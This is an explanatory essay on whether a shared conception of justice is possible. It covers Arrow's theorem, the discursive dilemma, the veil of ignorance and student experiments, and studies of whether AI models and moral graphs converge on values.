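Two of the three groups prefer giving the flute to Bob rather than Anne, two prefer Anne to Carla, and two prefer Carla to Bob. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though every voter has a coherent ranking. The French philosopher Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that this can happen.

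The chair of the meeting could break the circle by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the third claimant in the second. If the first vote is between Bob and Anne, Carla wins the second. If it is between Anne and Carla, Bob wins, and if it is between Carla and Bob, Anne wins. The order of the votes determines who gets the flute, even though no one changes their mind about justice.

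The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem is not limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes his conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. Applied to the flute, they are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any coherent rankings people may have.
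2. **Social ordering.** The result is a ranking and never a circle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks Bob above Anne, the result does too.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the result ranks Bob above Carla depends only on how each person ranks Bob against Carla.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows.

No rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people.

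Majority voting fails the second condition. A rule that gives each child two points for a first place and one for a second always produces a ranking, but it fails the fourth condition. Suppose three voters rank Carla first, Bob second and Anne third, while two rank Bob first, Anne second and Carla third. Bob wins with seven points to Carla's six. The two voters then hear Anne play badly and move her below Carla. No voter has changed their preference between Bob and Carla, but Carla now wins with eight points to Bob's seven.

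Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting its conditions can derive a collective conception of justice from every possible set of individual rankings, so a faster computer would not help. This does not support the sceptic's claim that the obstacle lies in the nature of justice, because the theorem applies equally to friends choosing between three restaurants. A rule may also still work for some sets of rankings.

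### Three judges who share a definition

A shared definition would not always solve the problem. Suppose three judges agree that a wage is just if and only if the worker deserves it and it meets her needs, and they have to decide whether a cleaner's wage is just.

| | Does she deserve it? | Is it sufficient for her needs? | Is it just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
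| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the definition correctly. But by majority vote, the judges find that she deserves the wage, that it is sufficient, and that it is unjust, which contradicts the definition they all accept. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and Christian List (2012) notes that it generalises Condorcet's paradox.

The court could vote only on the two conditions and work out the verdict from them. It would then call the wage just, although two of the three judges think it unjust. Or it could vote only on the verdict and call the wage unjust, but then it could not tell the employer what was wrong with the wage, because a majority rejects each possible reason. This matters if people want a definition of justice so that they can predict and check decisions.

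List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can always give consistent and complete answers if it counts all the judges equally and decides every question in the same way, using only their answers to that question. The judges can avoid this problem by treating some questions as more basic than others, as they do when they vote only on the two conditions, but they would then need to agree on which questions are basic.

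### Ways around the impossibility

The rankings in the flute case leave out how strongly people feel. If the egalitarians care much more about the difference between Bob and Carla than the libertarians do, that seems relevant. Suppose each group scores the options from 0 to 10:

| Group | Anne | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Utilitarians | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Libertarians | 0 | 5 | 10 |
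| Total | 19 | 15 | 15 |

Adding the scores gives the flute to Anne and removes the circle. But the total is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of feeling in every group. If libertarians feel twice as strongly as their scores suggest, doubling those scores gives Carla 25, Bob 20 and Anne 19. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring each person's strength of preference separately does not avoid Arrow's result, so the scores also have to be comparable between people. Even then, adding them has to be justified. A utilitarian will find this natural, but a libertarian will deny that Carla's right to the flute depends on how strongly other people feel about it.

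People's rankings may also be similar enough for majority voting to work. List points out that unanimity would remove the problem but is not necessary. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting produces no circles when preferences are single-peaked, at least with an odd number of voters. Preferences are single-peaked when people can put the options in one common order, such as from the lowest tax to the highest, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. If one voter wants no school tax, another wants $100 and a third wants $200, then $100 beats each of the others by two votes to one.

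The three groups cannot put the children in an order like this. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last, but each child comes last for one of the groups. Morreau explains in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2025) that Black's result rules out any such order for the rankings in Condorcet's paradox.

Preferences about taxes do not always fit Black's condition either. Someone might prefer no public schools, but think that if the government runs schools, they should be good. She would rank a tax of $0 first, $200 second and $100 last. If another voter ranks $100 first and $0 second, and a third ranks $200 first and $100 second, majority voting again produces a cycle: $0 beats $200, $200 beats $100, and $100 beats $0. So Black's solution requires voters to see the choice as one between more and less of the same thing, though they can disagree about the right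 tax.

A council could also drop one of Arrow's conditions. It might use the points rule and accept that Anne's bad playing affects the choice between Bob and Carla. Or it might give up on a complete ranking and put one option above another only when everyone does. It could then say that giving the flute to any of the children is better than smashing it. This fits Sen's view that people can agree about some injustices without a theory of perfect justice, but the council would still need another way to decide which child gets the flute.

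The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists, and Calculators* objects that accepting whatever a particular procedure produces copes with Arrow's result but doesn't solve the problem, because whatever was unsatisfactory about the procedure remains. The objection is fair, but coping may be enough for a council that needs a decision soon. It is less satisfactory for someone who wanted to learn from the outcome what justice is.

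### Choosing the rule is also a question of justice

Before a vote, someone must decide who can take part. India and China together would have more than a third of the votes if each person in the world had one, but only about one in a hundred if each country had one. In the six-dollar experiment, people in these two countries were unusually willing to accept inequality due to luck, so the choice could change the result. Defenders of either rule will appeal to justice, citing the equality of individuals for the first and the equality of nations for the second.

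The three groups could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote, and they could disagree about that one too. A libertarian like Dominiak would object to holding the vote at all, because if the flute already belongs to Carla, even a fair vote has no authority to give it to someone else. For him, asking who should vote assumes that the flute is common property.

This regress only partly supports the sceptic's claim that combining people's views already requires a conception of justice. Judges who disagree about the flute may all think that each judge should have one vote, and they can accept that rule, which is all a vote requires, without sharing a conception of how to divide flutes. Voting fails when their disagreement about justice extends to the procedure, as it does with Dominiak.

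A similar problem affects theories that say most laws are justified by the procedure that selects them. Henrik Kugelberg (2022) argues in *Social choice problems with public reason proceduralism* that this view is vulnerable to the known problems of social choice, although he thinks liberals have ways to deal with them. If several procedures are equally easy to justify but would select different laws, justifying the procedure does not explain why people should live under one law rather than another.

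### A graph of values

Some artificial intelligence researchers have tried to combine people's values without averaging them or holding an ordinary vote. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted a set of values that could guide a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that averaging ignores the circumstances in which a value applies and what people learn as they get older. For example, a parent of ten children may know things about patience that the average person does not.

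They also object to collecting general statements for people to approve. In an earlier project by the AI company Anthropic, members of the public wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot. One of the resulting principles was that the chatbot should always do the right thing. People with very different conceptions of what is right can support that, just as they can support Rawls's concept of justice.

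Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a son who refused to do his homework, and a third person wanted to know what weapons the rioters of January 6th had used. The process then had four steps:

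1. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what the reply should take into account, and about choices the participant had made in their own life.
2. It wrote a "values card" listing what the participant pays attention to when choosing in this way. The participant could edit the card. Two people who both said they valued honesty might get different cards, one about admitting uncertainty and the other about saying what they feel.
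3. The language model GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of them and said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting network a moral graph.

PageRank, a method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, identifies the leading values. Each arrow runs from one value to another that people think is wiser, and it counts for more if many other arrows point to the value it comes from. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the support for A also helps D.

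The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% of the participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. That 89% included people whose value had not come out on top, so many of them seem to have accepted a result they had not proposed.

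But the method only partly avoids the earlier problems. A majority still decides where each arrow goes. The researchers ignored the arrows in the one circle, and made no recommendation in about 4% of cases, where they could not reconcile two values. The ranking also depended on the rule used. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They see this result as a success, because the method found relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Someone who thinks every vote should count equally could see it as a bias.

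GPT-4's stories may have influenced the answers too. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they admit that a convincing story might sway people. They also say nobody yet knows how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures.

The greatest difficulty for a theory of justice comes at the start, in the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and the chatbot tries to find a more personal value behind such statements. A participant who began with "Abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find someone wiser to talk to, which people on both sides could accept as good advice. But conceptions of justice are largely claims about which social arrangements are right, so the interview leaves out what the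 two sides would argue about if they had to write a law. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot settle questions about who wins and who loses.

### Public input since 2024

Companies have since asked people in more countries. In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. The company compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the values and rules it wants its models to follow. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people largely agreed with the document, and the company changed parts of it where they did not. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

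Unlike the moral graph, the survey reached beyond one country, and it led to changes in rules that a company was already using. But OpenAI had written the document and decided which changes to adopt. The participants had less influence over the result than voters have over a law, and their general agreement with the document does not show that they would have written the same one. A thousand people are enough to find objections that a company had missed, but too few to reveal much about disagreement within most countries, where much of the disagreement about fairness lies.

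The survey also recorded the views people held when OpenAI asked them. Klingefjord and colleagues were more interested in how people's values improve. They hope a system much more intelligent than people could one day add new values and arrows to a moral graph. People would check each addition by judging whether it was a gain in wisdom, as the 500 Americans did with the stories.

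## Would more knowledge or intelligence bring agreement?

Philosophers have long argued that people would agree about right and wrong if they knew more and reasoned better. People have already given up many moral views because they learned more or reasoned better. Courts once executed people as witches partly because they believed witches killed their neighbours by magic. To reject those verdicts, people only needed to know that magic does not work; they did not need a new conception of justice. Bias can also distort moral views, as when slave owners persuaded themselves that slavery was good for the people they enslaved. So can inconsistency, as when a manager condemns favouritism in other departments but hires her own brother.

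The argument for convergence generalises from these cases:

1. Many moral disagreements result from false beliefs, bias or inconsistency.
2. Better information and reasoning would remove these causes.
3. So people who were fully informed, impartial and consistent would agree about morality.

The first step is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if these causes account for nearly all moral disagreement. Otherwise, removing them would leave a smaller dispute between people who had made no mistakes.

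### Ideal observers and rational agents

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth built the conditions for agreement into the meaning of moral words. On his account, an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what each person's life is like, has no personal interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Nobody could meet such an observer, unlike Hume's true judges, who were skilled critics.

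The word "any" makes this a demanding definition. If two ideal observers reacted differently to a school tax, the tax would be neither right nor wrong. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that full information and impartiality might not make the observers react alike. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi of Arizona, who let their children play roughly with captured birds. The birds seldom lived long. Brandt looked for a factual belief, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, that would explain why the Hopi minded this less than he did, but he found none.

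In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith asked what people would want if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that were as coherent as possible. He thought an act was right if fully rational people would all want it done in the circumstances. He admitted that they might not converge, in which case there would be no moral facts. But he was hopeful, because moral argument has brought people to agree about matters such as slavery. This is some evidence for convergence, although wars and laws also helped end slavery, and people may have changed their minds partly because their institutions had changed.

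In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought this agreement would be evidence that moral beliefs are true, not what makes them true. But he conceded that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to defend the view that they can recognise moral truths.

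The claim that people would agree if they were free of distorting influences depends on what counts as a distortion. An egalitarian might say that a libertarian's attachment to property distorts his judgment, and the libertarian might say that envy of the rich distorts hers. If having the wrong values counts as a distortion, people without distortions will agree, but only because the definition excludes everyone who disagrees. The claim is interesting only if someone can identify the distortions without first deciding who is right.

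### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as everyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thought this man was clearly irrational.

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street defended the imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. She argued that he seems irrational because any real person who claimed this indifference would probably be confused or have other desires that conflicted with it. If we imagine in detail someone whose desires all fit together, it is no longer obvious what mistake he has made. Street made the same point about an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer.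 He could know everything about his victims' pain and still have no reason, by his own standards, to stop. If Street is right, information and consistency improve the values a person starts with but do not lead everyone to the same ones.

Parfit could answer that Caligula fails to see that another person's agony is a reason not to cause it. But this would not persuade anyone who doubts that there are such reasons, and people who already accept them do not need convergence as proof. Another answer is that Street's characters are hardly human. People have similar bodies and needs, and all grow up depending on others. They might converge even if some imaginary beings would not, and a definition for billions of people would require only that people converge.

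### Insults in a corridor

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), argued that ordinary moral differences between societies count against objective values. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round. He held that scientists usually disagree because their evidence is incomplete, whereas moral disagreement is easier to explain by different ways of life than by people perceiving the same moral facts badly.

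Moral realists, who believe moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, reply that societies may be applying the same principles in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people often react directly to an act, without deriving their judgment from any general principle.

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen to test such claims. The research examined the "culture of honor" among white men in the southern United States. In such a culture, a man who ignores an insult loses his reputation, so he may have to answer it with violence. Nisbett and Cohen traced this to the herders who settled much of the South. A herder's animals were easy to steal, and the law was often far away, so it helped to be known as someone who fought back.

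Cohen, Nisbett and their colleagues published a series of experiments in 1996 with white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan. An assistant bumped into some of the students in a narrow corridor and called each one an "asshole", while others walked through without being insulted. Observers thought that 85% of the insulted southerners looked more angry than amused, compared with 35% of the insulted northerners. The researchers also tested the students' saliva for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises when men prepare to compete or fight.

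| | Rise in cortisol | Rise in testosterone |
|---|---|---|
| Southerners, insulted | 79% | 12% |
| Southerners, not insulted | 42% | 4% |
| Northerners, insulted | 33% | 6% |
| Northerners, not insulted | 39% | 4% |

In another version, a very large man then walked towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

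Cohen and Nisbett also wrote to employers across the country as an imaginary job applicant who had been in prison. In some letters, he said he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of having slept with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. In others, he said he had stolen cars to support his family. Employers in the South and West answered the letter about the killing more sympathetically than northern employers did, but there was no such difference for the letter about the thefts. One southern shop owner wrote that anyone could have been in the killer's position.

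Doris and Plakias argued that the usual explanations of disagreement do not apply here. Northerners and southerners both knew what had happened in the bar, neither had a personal interest in it, and there is no sign that southerners reason worse. So the two groups would probably still disagree in ideal conditions.

Realists can reply that the corridor experiments measured anger and willingness to confront someone, and a man can be furious while thinking it would be wrong to hit anyone. The letters come closer to moral judgment, but an employer may sympathise with an applicant without thinking the killing was justified. The disagreement may also be partly factual, about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. If he lives among people with a culture of honour, he may be right to expect more attacks, and a northerner who moved there might come to agree. If he keeps retaliating against insults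 in a place where this protects nobody, a realist can say that reflection would correct the habit.

The experiments show that two groups in one country react very differently to the same insult. But nobody asked the students or employers to examine their views together, so the difference might not survive reflection. Realists, however, have no example of people reaching agreement under ideal conditions, so this evidence does not settle the argument for either side.

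### The burdens of judgment

Rawls thought that free people would continue to disagree even if none of them made a mistake. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called the causes of such disagreement the burdens of judgment. He listed six, which also apply to the dispute about a school tax:

1. The evidence is complex and conflicting. Economists may disagree about how many children private charity would reach.
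2. People who agree on which considerations matter may give them different weights.
3. Concepts are vague in hard cases. It may be unclear how much schooling counts as basic.
4. People assess evidence and weigh values in the light of their whole experience. A teacher and a shopkeeper may have learned different things about taxes and schools.
5. There are considerations of different kinds on both sides, which make an overall judgment difficult.
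6. No society has room for every value, so people must choose between some that they cherish.

More knowledge would help with the evidence, and a more exact definition could make "basic schooling" less vague, although people would have to agree on the definition. Greater intelligence seems less likely to settle how much property should count against literacy. A brilliant adviser could work out what follows from each weighting, but the teacher and the shopkeeper might still choose different ones.

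Rawls attributed endless disputes to how people form judgments rather than to particular concepts, as Gallie did, so his explanation also covers disputes about religion and philosophy. He thought freedom makes disagreement more likely, because only a government that used force could keep everyone to one complete view of how to live.

Rawls still hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could agree on political principles. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice for much the same reasons they disagree about religion. This is a serious problem for Rawls, because most of the examples above concern a tax, not a religious doctrine.

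### One veil, two principles

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed a way to choose principles of justice impartially. People imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they are rich or poor, talented or untalented, or what they believe about the good life. Since nobody can favour principles that suit their own position, Rawls expected everyone to choose the same ones.

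The economist John Harsanyi had suggested a similar thought experiment in the 1950s but drew a different principle from it. Suppose people must choose between two societies, each with three equally large income groups:

| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society X | $20,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Society Y | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

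Harsanyi's chooser assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone. She therefore maximises her expected utility, which is the average utility of everyone in the society:

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

Utility here measures how good a person's life would be for her, and extra money may add less utility as she gets richer. If utility is the logarithm of income, average utility is about 10.81 in society X and 10.58 in society Y, so she chooses X. A chooser who dislikes risk more might choose Y.

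Rawls's chooser has no probabilities, so she compares the worst positions and chooses society Y, where the poorest third have $30,000 instead of $20,000. Rawls called the resulting rule the difference principle. Once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, it permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He thought people should be this cautious because they are choosing once for their whole lives, might find the worst outcomes intolerable, and must be able to keep the agreement when the veil is lifted.

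Harsanyi objected in 1975 that Rawls's rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, leads to absurd decisions. A New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago if she could get there only by plane, because the plane might crash. Rawls replied that his rule was for choosing a society's basic structure, not for every risky decision.

Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what impartiality is. For Harsanyi, an equal chance of being each person gives everyone's interests equal weight. Rawls thought that adding up utilities treats a society like a single person, who may accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. He objected that in a society the losses and gains go to different people. Calculating utilities more accurately would not settle this disagreement. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how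 anyone could know that all rational people would accept either principle.

### Student groups behind the veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argued that one philosopher cannot predict what a varied group would agree on and that researchers should find out by experiment. They asked groups of five university students to choose one of four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

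*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each student ranked the principles, saw examples of what they implied, and took a test to check that she understood them. She then chose a principle in four practice rounds, after which a random draw put her in one of five income classes and she received a dollar for every $10,000 of her imaginary income. Finally, the group discussed the principles for at least five minutes and tried to reach a unanimous decision, which it confirmed by secret ballot. This decision determined a larger payment, but the students did not know which incomes would be available or which class they would be in. If they failed to agree, a random draw determined their payment.

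*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had used such experiments to test two predictions the researchers found in Rawls: that people would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. Most groups agreed, but 78% of the groups described in the book chose a floor on income, and apparently only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Harsanyi's prediction did little better if we take his principle to be maximising average income, although strictly he wanted to maximise utility.

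Under the standard conditions, all 14 North American groups and nine of the 12 Polish groups that Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared chose the floor. Polish and North American students had different views about luck, minorities and individual achievement, but these differences did not help predict which principle a group would choose. With so few groups, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

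The groups agreed less about how high the floor should be. Most of those that chose a floor set it between $10,000 and $14,000, but one chose $2,000 and others $24,000. Students argued about whether a high floor would discourage work and whether people who refused to work deserved it. The common principle they had adopted did not specify an amount, so a libertarian who wanted a very low floor and an egalitarian who wanted a very high one could both accept it.

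The experiment also gave the students reasons to agree. They chose from a short list, and failing to agree would have left their payment to chance. The spectators who divided six dollars in 60 countries were also impartial, because they had nothing to gain, but they disagreed a good deal. Hiding people's interests may help them strike a bargain without giving them the same conception of justice.

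### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would replace the group discussion with a prediction of what people would want if they knew more. In his simple example, Fred wants box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B. A powerful AI would make such predictions about everyone and act on the wishes that cohere.

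Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone would want the same things if they knew more and thought faster. He distinguished three problems. Spread means that his proposed AI cannot predict what a person would come to want, muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance means that the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. He wanted the AI to need strong agreement before steering humanity towards a particular future and much less agreement before holding back. It would not add up people's conflicting extrapolated wishes and impose the winner. Arrow's theorem does not rule out this approach, since the AI would not have to rank every option.

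If extrapolated egalitarians, utilitarians and libertarians still disagreed about Sen's flute, the AI would therefore leave the question open. This is a more modest aim than finding a definition of justice for everyone. But it isn't neutral, because if nobody acts, Carla keeps the flute, which is the outcome the libertarian wants.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) suggests a difficulty with extrapolating what a person would want if she knew more. She might not be able to know what every life is like from the inside. Part of living as an Amish person, for example, may be not knowing the alternatives well. If she instead tries out different lives one after another, the order may affect what she ends up wanting. An AI would then have to choose between several extrapolations of the same person, and more computing power would not show which one has authority.

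Someone must also decide whom to include. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether to include the dead, future people and animals. Yudkowsky's conditions are not neutral, either. He wanted to know what people would wish if they had grown up further together, but people who grow up together influence each other, so this condition might create the agreement that the prediction was meant to discover. A religious person could also reject the wishes of a better-read version of herself who had lost her faith.

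Yudkowsky soon considered the essay obsolete. According to LessWrong's entry on the proposal, he thought he had confused how to start such an AI with what a good world would be like. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that making the first powerful AI pursue people's extrapolated wishes was unworkable because it was far too complicated to get right on the first try. This doubt is about engineering and doesn't settle whether people's wishes would cohere.

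### A view from everywhere?

Language models learn from text by a vast number of people, so they might seem to combine human views without any extrapolation. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a model's judgments could approximate a choice behind Rawls's veil. People behind the veil have to forget who they are. A model has no class, sex or nationality, but it has learned from text about many different lives. Neuman calls this possibility a "view from everywhere".

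He writes in the abstract that the paper presents data comparing the judgments of people, models trained only to predict text, and models with further training. But the first version, dated 6 October 2026, contains no such data. It proposes experiments instead, so his suggestion is still a hypothesis.

The proposed experiments are sensible. Researchers could ask a model to choose a policy without giving it an identity, after telling it that it is rich or poor, and after telling it that it could turn out to be anyone. They could also invent groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, vary which is worst off, and then give the groups familiar names, such as Christians and Muslims, while keeping the facts the same. If the model's choices changed with the names, it would be responding to associations with them as well as to the facts.

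Neuman gives several explanations for why a model might favour the poor. It could be applying a principle like Rawls's, averaging the positions in its training text, repeating what educated English-speaking professionals tend to write, or following later training that rewarded answers about fairness and inclusion. An earlier paper, *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), discussed evidence that most commercial models give politically liberal answers. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models from four companies had very similar moral profiles, roughly matching the morality common in Western, educated and rich countries, although their answers changed with the wording of a question. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), the models treated most topics as more acceptable, and less disputed between cultures,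 than surveys show. That study is weak evidence about current models because it included some as old as GPT-2, but together these results seem to reflect the views of some places more than those of the whole world.

Neuman acknowledges that wealthy and literate people produce more text than others, and that outsiders have written much of the text about marginalised groups. A company could add more writing from neglected traditions, but it would have to decide whether to weight each tradition by population, past exclusion or something else, and Neuman thinks no choice is neutral. He therefore gives models only an advisory role, and argues that a government cannot consult a community by asking a model what its members would say.

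### When models agree with one another

If a view from everywhere existed, we might expect different models to find it. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from American and Chinese companies. Their overall agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All five gave the same verdict in 79 scenarios, but their agreement on the other 21 was only 0.08. That figure is low partly because it covers only the scenarios on which the models disagreed, but philosophers also dispute most of those scenarios, such as torturing a prisoner to find a bomb.

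Madur also tested whether more reasoning brings agreement. When each model reasoned before it answered, agreement on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. In four scenarios where the models had been unanimous, one model disagreed with the others after reasoning. Some models reasoned only a modest amount, so the test does not show what much longer reflection would do. Agreement on the easier scenarios may not show much either, because the models' training data probably included discussions of famous cases such as the trolley problem.

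Other tests give a mixed picture:

- Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different moral considerations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow as models become more capable.
- *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models behaved more alike on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Its authors leave open whether the models are converging on one set of values or merely becoming more consistent.
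- In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), one model, Qwen 2.5, agreed only weakly with the rest, with scores between 0.32 and 0.44 on a similar scale.

Some of these results are compatible, since two models can give the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the verdicts and reasons of models and human annotators on 500 short cases. Three leading models agreed with one another 91% of the time and with the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. But when an act was wrong, the models and people often chose different principles to explain why, such as disrespect instead of a broken promise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' choices of principles overlapped with one another by 0.69 but with people's choices by only 0.35. People's choices overlapped with each other by 0.42, less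 than the models' did.

Deck and colleagues repeated the veil of ignorance experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents chose an average income with a floor in 29 of 33 groups, compared with 23 of 34 human groups, and their groups failed to agree less than half as often as the human ones. The principle chosen depended on whether the models were Chinese or American, and agents working in Spanish kept more varied preferences than those working in English or Mandarin. The veil probably hid nothing from the agents, since their payments were only symbolic. They may also have learned the popular answer from published accounts of the original experiment.

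Agreement among models would be stronger evidence if they had reached their answers independently. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that they did, including overlapping collections of web pages and similar designs and training methods. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models that rated school lessons agreed more with one another than with human experts.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent evidence such agreement provides. They had models choose the better of two answers in cases where a trusted label identified the right choice. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

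*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. The three models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, and they did not test moral dilemmas.

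Their method cannot be applied directly to a dispute about justice, because it requires an independent way to tell which answers are wrong. If three models all answer in favor of a school tax, a libertarian may think they share an error, while an egalitarian may think they are all correct. Counting the models does not help the two people decide who is right. Agreement would be more informative if the models had been trained on very different traditions, with different methods, and reached their conclusion for reasons that both sides could examine.

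### Why mathematics is different

AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics, but they may not do the same in ethics, where mistakes are harder to check. If three models make the same mistake in a proof, people can still find it by writing the proof in a formal language and running a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by accepted rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how many others believe it or what text trained its author. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the claim they care about, but that is usually a much narrower question than the original problem. Socrates made a similar contrast when he told Euthyphro that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic but quarrel over what is just.

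A program could also check parts of an argument about justice, such as whether two of Nozick's principles contradict each other, or whether Rawls's difference principle favours one tax over another given certain forecasts. This could settle disputes that come from bad reasoning, but not disputes about which principles to start from, unless one side's principles turned out to be inconsistent.

Mathematicians do not all accept the same starting points either. Some reject the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections without a rule for making them, but they can still agree that a theorem follows from it. They can also study geometries in which parallel lines behave differently, without choosing one for every purpose. But a government must decide whether to collect the school tax, even if it has proofs of what follows from Nozick's principles and from Rawls's.

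## Can people agree on common rules without a common definition?

In the 1980s, a United States commission wrote guidelines for sentencing people convicted of federal crimes, relying heavily on past sentences. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that the commission could not have worked out a more rational scheme because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". He suggested ranking every crime by how much punishment it deserves and comparing the result with friends' rankings, which he said would not match.

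The commission's members had no common conception of just punishment, but they still produced rules that judges could apply. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Breyer and argues that much of the law works this way.

### Settling the case

Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept a rule or a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Three people may support a law that protects endangered species, one because she thinks we have duties to nature, another because he wants stable ecosystems, and the third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The law can take effect before they settle which reason is best.

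People can reach these agreements at different levels:

| What people agree on | What they leave open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Murder is wrong, but is abortion murder? |
| A mid-level principle | Both the theory behind it and the cases under it | Governments may not discriminate by race, but why not, and may they favour groups that have suffered discrimination? |
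| A decision and a narrow reason for it | The general theory | Jones broke the speed limit, whatever the purpose of punishment is |

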